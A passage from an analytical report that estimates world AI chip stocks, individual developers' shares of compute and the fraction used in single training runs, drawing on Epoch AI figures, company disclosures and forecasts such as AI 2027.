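| Amazon Trainium2 | 575,000 | none given |

The Huawei range is narrow even though the information behind it is weak. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, so it combines outside analysts' estimates and calls the resulting ranges "relatively unprincipled". Its central estimate is that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025. The US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China.

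The world total is more certain than most of its parts. If every chip in that quarter's data except Trainium2 were at the bottom of its range, the combined H100e would be 19% lower. If they were all at the top, it would be 22% higher. Errors for different makers should partly cancel, so 20% is a cautious allowance for cumulative sales. That allowance doesn't cover the makers Epoch AI leaves out, such as Intel, Microsoft, Meta and several start-ups. Epoch AI thinks their chips together provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

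### The delay between sale and operation

Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready for installation, so its sales figures overstate the compute in operation. It estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, only the chips sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e, were operating by then. If it takes two quarters, the figure falls to about 12 million.

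A general rule follows if the stock of chips sold grows steadily. Suppose that it multiplies by *g* every year and that chips start work *L* years after their sale. The chips operating today are the ones sold by a date *L* years ago, when the stock was smaller by a factor of *g* to the power *L*:

compute in operation = compute sold ÷ g^L

The stock tripled in 2025, so *g* is 3. For a one-quarter lag, 3^0.25 is 1.32 and the rule gives 15.2 million H100e. For a two-quarter lag, 3^0.5 is 1.73 and the rule gives 11.5 million. Both results are about 5% below Epoch AI's figures. The rule assumes exponential growth, but sales were about 4 million H100e in each of the last two quarters of 2025, so by the end of the year the stock was growing more slowly than the annual rate.

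The table shows the share of sold compute that the rule puts in operation at different growth rates.

| Growth of stock per year | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 2.6× | 79% | 62% | 38% |
| 3× | 76% | 58% | 33% |

The middle row is the most recent. Peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026). At that rate, the 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 would have grown to about 31 million by mid-2026. About 25 million of these would be in operation by then if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, or 19 million if they take two quarters.

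A constant lag of three or six months between sale and operation reduces the amount of compute operating at any given time but doesn't change its growth rate. Growth slows if the lag lengthens. For example, if the total compute sold kept tripling every year while the lag rose from three months to six over one year, operating compute would grow only 2.3-fold in that year.

There is little evidence on how long the lag is. Epoch AI assumes one quarter because CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late 2025 CoreWeave had cut this to "within weeks". However, Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker such as Dell takes the chips, some time before the data center receives them. CoreWeave also specializes in bringing chips online quickly, so other buyers may be slower.

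The right lag also varies by maker. Amazon described 1.4 million Trainium2 chips as "landed", which could mean delivered or already running. If they were already running, applying a lag would count the delay twice. This would matter little for the world total, but it could matter for an estimate of the compute available to a developer that relies heavily on Trainium.

### Failures and retirement

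Epoch AI's sales totals include every chip sold since its records began, even those that have since broken or been switched off. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years and considers the effect of these losses on the total small. By the lag rule, chips more than *T* years old make up a fraction 1 ÷ g^T of everything sold. If the stock triples every year, retiring all chips after three years therefore removes only 4% of it, and retiring them after six years removes about 0.1%.

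Early failures matter somewhat more because they also affect new chips. With the stock tripling annually, the average chip is only about eleven months old. If 10% of the chips in service failed permanently every year and nobody replaced them, the working stock would be about 9% smaller. A 5% failure rate would reduce it by less than 5%. Warranty replacements and repairs would shrink both reductions.

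If growth slows, a long-range forecast has to account for the retirement of old chips. When sales grow 1.5-fold a year, chips over three years old make up 30% of all those ever sold, and chips over six years old make up 9%. A forecaster who expects sales to level off by 2030 therefore needs an assumption about chip lifespan, though it has little effect on a count of chips in 2026.

Operators may also retire chips before they break. Based on Epoch AI's power ratings, an A100, the generation before the H100, uses about 1,270 watts per H100e, and a B300 uses about 550. An operator that can't get more electricity could therefore more than double its peak compute by replacing A100s with B300s. Power shortages could thus shorten chip lifespans as well as delay new installations.

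### Waiting for buildings and power

Installation takes weeks or months only if the building is ready. Roughly 4 million H100e were sold in each of the last two quarters of 2025. At the B300's power rating, each quarter's chips would draw about 2.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI notes that a whole data center typically draws about twice as much as its chips, so the industry needed more than 4 gigawatts of new capacity for each quarter's sales.

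Epoch AI has estimated typical lead times, from planning an expansion to having it ready. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year. An ordinary large data center takes one to two years, and a very large one, or the power plant to supply it, takes two to three. Individual projects vary widely. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days, while Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site, planned to exceed 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years.

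These lead times shouldn't go into the lag formula. A company normally starts the building long before the chips arrive, so a two-year construction project adds no delay if it finishes on schedule. Only the time that chips spend waiting counts:

lag = installation time + time the chips wait for the site

If the stock of chips triples annually and every chip starts work a quarter after it is sold, 76% of sold compute is running. If 10% of chips instead wait a full year because their site has no power, the share falls to 72%. At the end of 2025, this would have meant 14.3 million H100e running instead of 15.2 million. A few badly delayed sites therefore have a limited effect on the world total, but they can cause a much larger error in a forecast of the largest training run, since that run may depend on one of them.

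Customers can also respond to a shortage of sites by ordering fewer chips, in which case the delay appears as lower sales. Epoch AI predicted roughly this kind of slowdown, estimating that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to lead times. World sales don't yet clearly show this slowdown. Epoch AI found that annual growth in the compute added each quarter fell from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold now. It saw signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had no recorded sales by July 2026.

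For the end of 2025, a plausible allowance is a 20% error in the sales count and a lag of one to six months between sale and operation. If these errors are independent, the compute in operation was about 11 million to 19 million H100e, roughly a third either side of the middle. This range is a judgement, not a tested 90% range. Uncertainty about the lag contributes slightly more to it than uncertainty about the sales count.

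### Where H100e misleads

Even a perfect count of H100e would leave out differences in memory and networking. An H100 and an H200 each count as one H100e, although the H200 has 141 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB. In Epoch AI's data, the B200 and B300 likewise both count as about 2.5 H100e, even though the B300 has more memory.

The choice of precision also matters for some chips, though Epoch AI says it makes no difference in most cases. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 counts as 0.26 H100e based on its reported 8-bit speed but would count as 0.35 based on its reported 16-bit speed.

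Memory and networking matter most during inference, when a finished model serves users. In November 2026, Li reported that the world's inference capacity for AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. A Russian trade-press account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold figure.

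The estimate uses Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which models how many agent requests a chip can handle at once. Each modelled request has 262,000 tokens of text already in memory and about 1,000 more to process. The chip has to store and repeatedly read a lot of data, so memory size, memory speed and the links between chips all affect the result. A GB300, which pairs the B300 with an Nvidia processor, has eight times the capacity of an H200 on this index but only about 2.5 times its peak 8-bit arithmetic speed. In mid-2026, the two Blackwell generations made up 73% of the world's agent inference capacity but 50% of its peak compute.

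The index is also a theoretical estimate. When Epoch AI tested it with Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. If the index overstates every chip's performance by the same factor, the 4.6-fold growth figure is unaffected. If it overstates only the B300 and GB300, which supply 47% of the estimated capacity, growth was closer to 3.5-fold, still well above the growth in peak arithmetic.

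H100e is a better measure for pre-training, where chips process large batches of text at once and do many calculations with each piece of data they read from memory. It is less suitable for reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which the model generates long attempts at tasks and learns from the results. Generating those attempts is inference, so H100e could understate how much new chips help a run that spends much of its time on it. Applying the 4.6-fold figure to pre-training, however, would overstate the growth in available compute by nearly 80%.

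The gap between the two measures may narrow with the next generation of chips. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's VR200, a Rubin chip, has about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300, a much smaller increase than the eightfold one from the H200 to the GB300.

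## How much of the world's compute one developer gets

Roughly 12 to 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025. Sales data don't show how many of them any one developer could use, because the companies that buy chips often rent them to someone else.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The estimates start from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among companies using analysts' figures, then checks the result against each company's spending on equipment and buildings. By this method, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025 and Meta for about 13%. Epoch AI counts Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium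 chips as belonging to the companies that designed them.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), calls this "partnering rather than owning".

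Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, but about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business, which rents chips to Anthropic and other customers. Meta owned 2.3 million H100e, more than OpenAI rented, but used a large part of them to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Estimating each developer's share from chip ownership would therefore give Google's AI lab 25% of the world's compute and OpenAI almost none, when each probably used 10% to 15%.

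Some compute is hard to assign to one company. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, using chips that OpenAI doesn't pay for and probably can't redirect. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total and estimates that including them would raise it by up to about 25%. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to its models, so Epoch includes them in Anthropic's total, where they make up roughly 10%. The narrower count is better for forecasting training runs, because a developer can't train on chips it doesn't control.

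### From power to H100e

OpenAI is the only one of these developers to have published its total capacity over several years. By Friar's account it had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures for IT power, the electricity that servers and networking equipment draw at their peak, without cooling. The conversion, added up over each type of chip in the fleet, is:

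H100e = IT power ÷ IT power per chip × H100e per chip

An H100 accounts for 1,275 watts of its server's power. Other IT equipment adds about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. A GB200, a Blackwell chip, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt can therefore power about 690 H100e of Hopper chips or 1,210 H100e of GB200s.

The estimate depends most on the assumed mix of chip generations. With 1,900 megawatts, OpenAI would have had 1.3 million H100e if all its chips were Hoppers and 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Developers rarely disclose their mix, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling outside China, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. A longer delay means more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells in the 2025 additions. Uncertainty about the delay alone can lower the result by 17% or raise it by 16%.

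For the end of 2025, this method gives about 1.5 Hoppers for every Blackwell, or 945 H100e per megawatt, which would total 1.8 million H100e. The full model also accounts for older A100s and possible errors in the power figure, and its median is 1.74 million H100e.

| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated compute | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
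| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 917 |

OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years because its power grew 9.5-fold and each megawatt supported 1.8 times as much compute. Rounding makes the early figures less certain, since 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Power could therefore have grown between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold in 2024, compared with between 2.8-fold and 3.5-fold in 2025.

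OpenAI may also have meant the power of whole facilities, including cooling. Epoch AI gives this reading a 10% chance, and it would cut the estimate for 2025 to just over 1 million H100e.

OpenAI's chip mix will be harder to infer for 2026. The company ran almost entirely on Nvidia chips in 2025, but Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, also lists AMD, Amazon's cloud, Broadcom and Cerebras among its suppliers.

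### From spending to H100e

The other method starts from what a developer pays to rent chips:

H100e = spending per year ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly, it reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate based on spending is 1.64 million H100e, which at that level of spending corresponds to a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. Long-term contracts in August 2025 cost $1.30 to $1.60 per hour, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and at those prices the same money would rent 1.7 to 2.1 million H100e.

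The spending estimate is only 6% below the power estimate, but the agreement is slightly weaker than it seems, since Epoch AI reads OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because this fits the spending estimate better. For the end of 2024, the estimates are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its power directly, while the spending method requires guessing how fast costs rose within each year.

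The best figure for Anthropic's power comes from its competitor OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW in 2025, according to Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. That is 74% of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's. One explanation Epoch AI suggested is that Anthropic's growth might have come late in the year.

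Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus supports that explanation. The company spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 (Mint, *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*). It spent $2.33 billion in the first half of that year and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). It therefore spent about $5 billion in the second half of 2025, twice as much as in the first. Interpolating between that half and the first half of 2026 gives a rate of about $13 billion a year at the end of 2025. That would rent 0.95 to 1.17 million H100e at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour.

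Epoch's estimate from the 1.4 GW figure is 1.19 million, so OpenAI's number for Anthropic looks about right. The check is rough because some of the money went to things other than chips, which inflates the result, while Anthropic's many Trainium chips and TPUs probably cost less than Nvidia's, which lowers it.

### Five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI combines this kind of evidence into estimates for the five developers it believes had the most compute. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI divisions of Google and Meta. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX. The last column shows each median divided by 16 million and by 12 million H100e in operation.

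| Developer | Median H100e | 90% range | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4–5% |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the world's operating compute if chips take one quarter to install and 51% if they take two.

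SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus data centers. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how much of an extension to Colossus 2 was running by New Year and how much compute the company rented elsewhere. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000.

DeepMind's range is the widest, at 1.5 million H100e from end to end. Google doesn't publish how much compute the lab gets, so Epoch AI starts with everything Google owned and works down. It takes 69% of the 5 million H100e as operating, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's AI compute went to its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, because Google counts business use of its Gemini models as cloud, and 57% of the other half:

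DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

The plausible range for this share is 32% to 67%. Applied to 3.4 million H100e, that range alone gives 1.1 to 2.3 million. Outside evidence doesn't narrow the range much. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of Google's compute, but that would take up most of the half that doesn't go to the cloud, leaving little for Gemini's consumer products, search and advertising.

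The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Its lab's share of the company's operating compute could be anywhere from 33% to 81%, a range that Epoch AI itself calls "vibe-sy". The range is proportionally slightly wider than DeepMind's, but Meta had a smaller fleet to divide.

### Assumed shares and measured shares

At the end of 2025, no developer used close to a third of the world's AI chips, the share Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed for the best-supplied company. OpenAI's share was 11% to 15%. Google owned 25%, but to train on all of those chips it would have had to take them away from cloud customers and its own products. A third is still defensible as a ceiling for 2030, but it was two to three times too high as an estimate of what a developer had in 2025. Dean's later forecast for *AI 2027*, a share of 15% to 20% for the two or three largest developers, starts much closer to the measured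 values.

Power gives a rough check on OpenAI's share. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling. Cooling and other losses typically add 10% to 70% to IT power, so with 1.9 GW of IT power, OpenAI's facilities needed 2.1 to 3.2 GW, or 7% to 11% of the total. That is consistent with its 9% share of compute (1.74 million of the 20 million H100e sold).

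The shares in the table are uncertain because both the developer's compute and the world stock are uncertain. The stock in operation was plausibly 11 to 19 million H100e. If the two errors are independent, OpenAI's share was between about 8% and 18%, a factor of 1.5 either side of 12%. Much of this error cancels if the forecaster multiplies the share by the same estimate of world stock used to calculate it, since an estimate that is too high makes the share too low. For a training run next year, it is simpler to start from OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e and ignore the world total. The share is needed for forecasts further ahead, when chip supply limits how much compute the developer can add.

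Figures for 2026 are still forecasts or partial counts. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in August that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic, though he may have been referring to power rather than H100e. Together, the two companies had 18% to 24% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If they get a third of the compute added in 2026 and the world's total grows 2.6-fold to threefold, they will have 28% to 30% at the end of the year.

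Sources agree less about how the two will divide it. Epoch AI cites third-party forecasts that each company will reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. Kim reports that OpenAI's memo puts Anthropic at 3 to 4 GW, but OpenAI wrote the memo to persuade investors of its own advantage.

### How long a share can keep growing

On the median estimates, OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, or about fourfold a year. The world stock grew about threefold in 2025. If both rates continued, OpenAI's share would rise by a third every year:

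share after *t* years = share today × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

The table shows how long OpenAI would take to reach a third or half of the world's compute. It also includes the more recent growth rate of the world's compute, 2.6-fold a year.

| Share at the end of 2025 | World growth per year | Years to one-third | Years to one-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 3× | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| 11% | 2.6× | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 15% | 3× | 2.8 | 4.2 |
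| 15% | 2.6× | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The room to gain share runs out sooner if Anthropic grows as fast. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, double their share in 2.5 years and hold about 80% within five years.

Developers would run into trouble before that, because other companies have tied up much of the existing compute in long contracts. Most growth therefore has to come from new chips. Suppose a developer has a share *s* of the world's stock and wants to quadruple its compute in a year when that stock triples. The developer must add three times what it has, while the world adds twice what it has, so the developer needs 3*s* ÷ 2, or 1.5 times its current share, of the new compute. With 15% of the stock it needs 22.5% of the new compute, and with two-thirds of the stock it needs all of it. If the world stock grows only 2.6-fold, the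 developer needs all the new compute once its share reaches 53%. The real limit must be lower, because Google, Meta and Microsoft are very unlikely to stop buying chips.

By the same formula, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need 27% to 37% of the compute added in 2026 to keep growing their compute fourfold while the world's grows threefold. Patel's estimate of a third is in the middle of that range, so their share still seems to be rising about as fast as it did in 2025.

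OpenAI's own plans suggest that its compute growth will slow. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 GW. Power would then grow 2.5-fold a year. If H100e per megawatt keeps improving by a third each year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year. According to the memo that Kim describes, OpenAI plans to have 30 GW by 2030. If that means the end of 2030, power would grow by only 36% a year after 2027, and compute by about 1.8-fold a year. OpenAI's share of world compute would then rise only if growth in world compute slowed to below 1.8-fold a year. Companies often revise such plans, but these plans don't support a forecast that extends fourfold growth to 2030.

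Money also limits growth. Once the leading developers grow no faster than the industry, fourfold growth requires the whole industry to grow fourfold. Epoch AI calculates that investment in AI data centers would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

A forecast for 2028 therefore depends heavily on the developer's share of the world's compute. If the world's stock triples annually, a developer whose compute grows fourfold each year will have 2.4 times as much after three years as one whose share stays constant. But extending the fourfold trend indefinitely would make the forecast too high, because OpenAI, starting from 11%, would have more than all the world's compute in under eight years.

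### Shares that change by contract

A developer can also gain or lose compute without anyone making a chip. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that xAI had built for itself, along with part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has over 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e, equal to 24% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI was left with about 1.1 million of the 1.4 million H100e that SpaceX had in Memphis by the middle of the year. The deal didn't change the world's total compute, and SpaceX still owned the chips.

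The deal also shows how the spending method can fail. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, that would rent 1.1 million H100e, four times the size of Colossus 1. The part of Colossus 2 included in the deal explains some of the difference, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may also be paying a large premium, in a year when rental prices had risen about 30% by May. Converting Anthropic's 2026 spending to compute at 2025 prices would therefore give too high an estimate.

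Such transfers can be temporary. Anthropic's lease runs to May 2029, according to *SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary that relies on press reports. Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company, agreed to rent another 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October 2026. After an initial period, either side can reportedly end that contract with 90 days' notice, which is shorter than many large training runs.

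## How much of a developer's compute goes into one run

OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, which it needed for serving ChatGPT's users as well as training new models. The run share is the fraction of a developer's compute used for one training run while that run lasts, and it depends on what else the developer is doing.

Serving users, or inference, takes a large part of the compute. Much of the rest goes to experiments, in which researchers train small or partial models to test ideas before using them in a large run. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones (synthetic data), and they train some models that they never release. The remainder goes to final training runs, which are the pre-training and post-training of the models that customers use. Everything except serving users counts as research and development (R&D).

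### OpenAI's compute budget in 2024

The most detailed breakdown starts from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to press reports, the company expected to spend $3 billion that year on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. The documents also listed $1 billion for research compute, amortized over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and so counted $2 billion for 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch added the two to get $5 billion of R&D compute.

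Epoch then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs. Models come out some time after their training, so it looked at those that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, which probably trained from May to September 2024. Epoch estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. The middle of each range gives:

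63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

For the other models, Epoch estimated training FLOP first and then converted it to dollars. It estimated that GPT-4o took 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, which would cost about $33 million at 40% utilization, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. The estimates for all the final runs add up to about $480 million.

| Use of OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Spending | Share of total |
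|---|---|---|
| Inference | $1.8 billion | about a quarter |
| Final training runs | about $0.5 billion | about 7% |
| Other R&D | about $4.5 billion | about two-thirds |

"Other R&D" is calculated by subtraction, so it includes synthetic data, unreleased models and failed runs as well as experiments. Final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute. That share would be 7% if OpenAI amortized its research compute over four years, and 12% if the $1 billion was the whole cost for 2024. The share depends more on the cost of GPT-4.5. With every input at the top of its range, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, and final runs would have taken about a quarter of R&D compute.

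### Two Chinese developers

MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final runs cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes these estimates and compares the results with OpenAI's.

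| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is too low, because the total still includes the research that went into the Hailuo models. Z.ai's share may be too high because its R&D figure covers only fees to outside suppliers, not its own hardware.

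Denain and Wu asked whether developers behind the frontier can skip experiments by copying what works elsewhere, which would leave more of their compute for final runs. The idea fits MiniMax but not Z.ai. The more useful result for forecasting the largest run is that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai all spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final runs, even though OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times the size of either of the others.

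These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail or researchers stop to look for bugs. If chips doing other R&D achieved half the utilization of those on final runs, final runs that took 10% of spending would account for 18% of the FLOP. The supply formula should use the share of spending, or preferably of chip time, because it accounts for utilization separately.

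### From a share of the year to a run share

It would be a mistake to put 10% straight into the formula. Denain and Wu's shares cover a whole year of R&D, while a run share covers only the weeks or months of the run. If the fleet stays the same size:

run share = share of the year's total compute × 365 ÷ days of training

A 90-day run that uses 8% of a developer's compute for the year occupies about 32% of the developer's chips while it lasts, because 90 days is about a quarter of a year. A forecaster who assumed the run used 8% of the chips for 90 days would estimate only about a quarter of its actual compute.

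GPT-4.5 allows a rough check. Training it cost an estimated $390 million, or 5.7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. The run lasted 122 days, which implies that it used 17% of OpenAI's compute during that time. Chip counts suggest a higher share. OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 to 386,000 H100 equivalents during the year, so it probably had about 200,000 in the middle of the run. Epoch estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips, which would be 20% to 50% of the fleet, with the midpoint at about a third.

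The two methods give different results because they imply different prices. OpenAI's total compute bill, divided by its estimated average fleet, comes to about $3.60 per H100e-hour, while Epoch assumed at most $3 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI may have paid more than Epoch thought, or had more chips than estimated from its disclosed power. The chip count is the better basis for estimating a run's share of compute because it doesn't require a price.

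### The split between research and inference in 2025

Inference took a much larger part of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Epoch AI describes the year's split between R&D and inference as roughly even, and other figures suggest that R&D had slightly more than half:

- Projections from 2025 put R&D compute at about $9 billion, or 55% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on compute.
- In a study of the economics of GPT-5, Epoch AI put inference at 40% of OpenAI's compute.
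- The Decoder relays a report that inference costs quadrupled in 2025. Starting from $1.8 billion, that would be $7.2 billion, or 44% of the total.

OpenAI's accounts are consistent with this. Its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, up from $2.65 billion a year earlier, according to TechSpot. If nearly all of that was inference, inference took about 46% of compute spending. R&D expenses were $19.18 billion, which is more than OpenAI's entire compute bill, so they must include a lot besides chips, such as salaries. The $10.59 billion of R&D spending that went to Microsoft is closer to a compute figure, though OpenAI also rents from other companies. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), the accounts come from audited figures reported by the Financial Times, which makes them more reliable than projections made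 for investors.

None of these splits includes the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. If those chips add 25% to OpenAI's total, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, R&D's share falls from 50% to 40%.

### Could 80% go to training?

Epoch AI derived the 80% training share in its 2024 study from an earlier argument that developers should spend about as much compute on running models as on training them. In any year, customers mostly use models from the year before. If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and inference takes as much compute as the previous year's training did, then:

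share for training = *g* ÷ (*g* + 1)

Fourfold growth gives 80%, twofold growth gives 67%, and no growth gives 50%.

OpenAI's spending hasn't followed this rule, because demand from users grew too fast. Inference in 2025 should have cost about as much as R&D did in 2024, which was $5 billion, but it cost more than $7 billion. The gap in compute was even wider, since chips had become cheaper per H100e. R&D's share of spending was 74% in 2024, fairly close to 80%, but fell to little more than half in 2025.

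A second problem is that the argument divides compute only between training and inference. It leaves out experiments and synthetic data, so it treats all R&D compute as available for one run. Even when OpenAI gave three-quarters of its compute to R&D, GPT-4.5 probably used no more than half of the fleet.

The 80% figure is easier to defend as a ceiling. Epoch pointed out that a company can use a new cluster for training first and inference later. Suppose OpenAI had done this from the end of 2025, starting with half its compute serving users and keeping that amount constant. It would have reached 80% once its total compute had grown 2.5-fold, which takes about eight months at fourfold annual growth. To reach 80% immediately, it would have had to cut the compute serving users by 60%. Either way, it would also have had to stop all its experiments. A government or company might do that for a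 single urgent run, but 80% would be a poor estimate for an ordinary year.

### Dean's 40%

For *AI 2027*, Dean estimated the breakdown of a leading developer's compute, using OpenAI as his example. He called the result "a best guess not an informed forecast".

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
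| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| AI systems doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The late 2027 column follows the scenario, in which AI systems do most of the research and compute for testing their ideas becomes scarce. The earlier columns are easier to check. Dean's 33% share for customers in 2024 is slightly above the 26% that Epoch's figures imply, and his 30% for 2025 is well below the actual share.

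The 40% for training runs is harder to support. Dean wrote that it was consistent with one pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on another 100,000 for two and a half months. He estimated that OpenAI had an average of 250,000 H100e in 2024, or 3 million chip-months over the year. The two jobs total 650,000 chip-months, which is 22% of that. Other training runs would have to make up the difference.

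Different definitions explain part of the gap between Dean's 40% and Epoch's 7%. Epoch counted only released models, while Dean's category could include large runs that failed or that OpenAI didn't release. But Dean left just 4% for experiments, and it's hard to see how unreleased models and synthetic data could account for nearly all of the two-thirds of spending that Epoch couldn't assign to final runs.

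He then forecasts individual runs by giving the whole training allocation to one model at a time. For example, a run from July 2025 to February 2026 uses 40% of the leading developer's compute for eight months and reaches 4e27 FLOP. This leaves no training compute for a second model, or for the smaller versions that developers usually sell alongside their largest.

### How much the run share decides

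The table applies several run shares to OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e. Every run lasts 90 days at 40% utilization of the 16-bit peak.

| Assumption | Chips in the run | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of all compute | 1.39 million H100e | 4.3e27 FLOP |
| All R&D compute, at half of the total | 870,000 H100e | 2.7e27 FLOP |
| 40% of all compute | 696,000 H100e | 2.1e27 FLOP |
| GPT-4.5's run share, about 32% | 557,000 H100e | 1.7e27 FLOP |
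| A fifth of R&D compute | 174,000 H100e | 5e26 FLOP |
| A tenth of R&D compute | 87,000 H100e | 2.7e26 FLOP |

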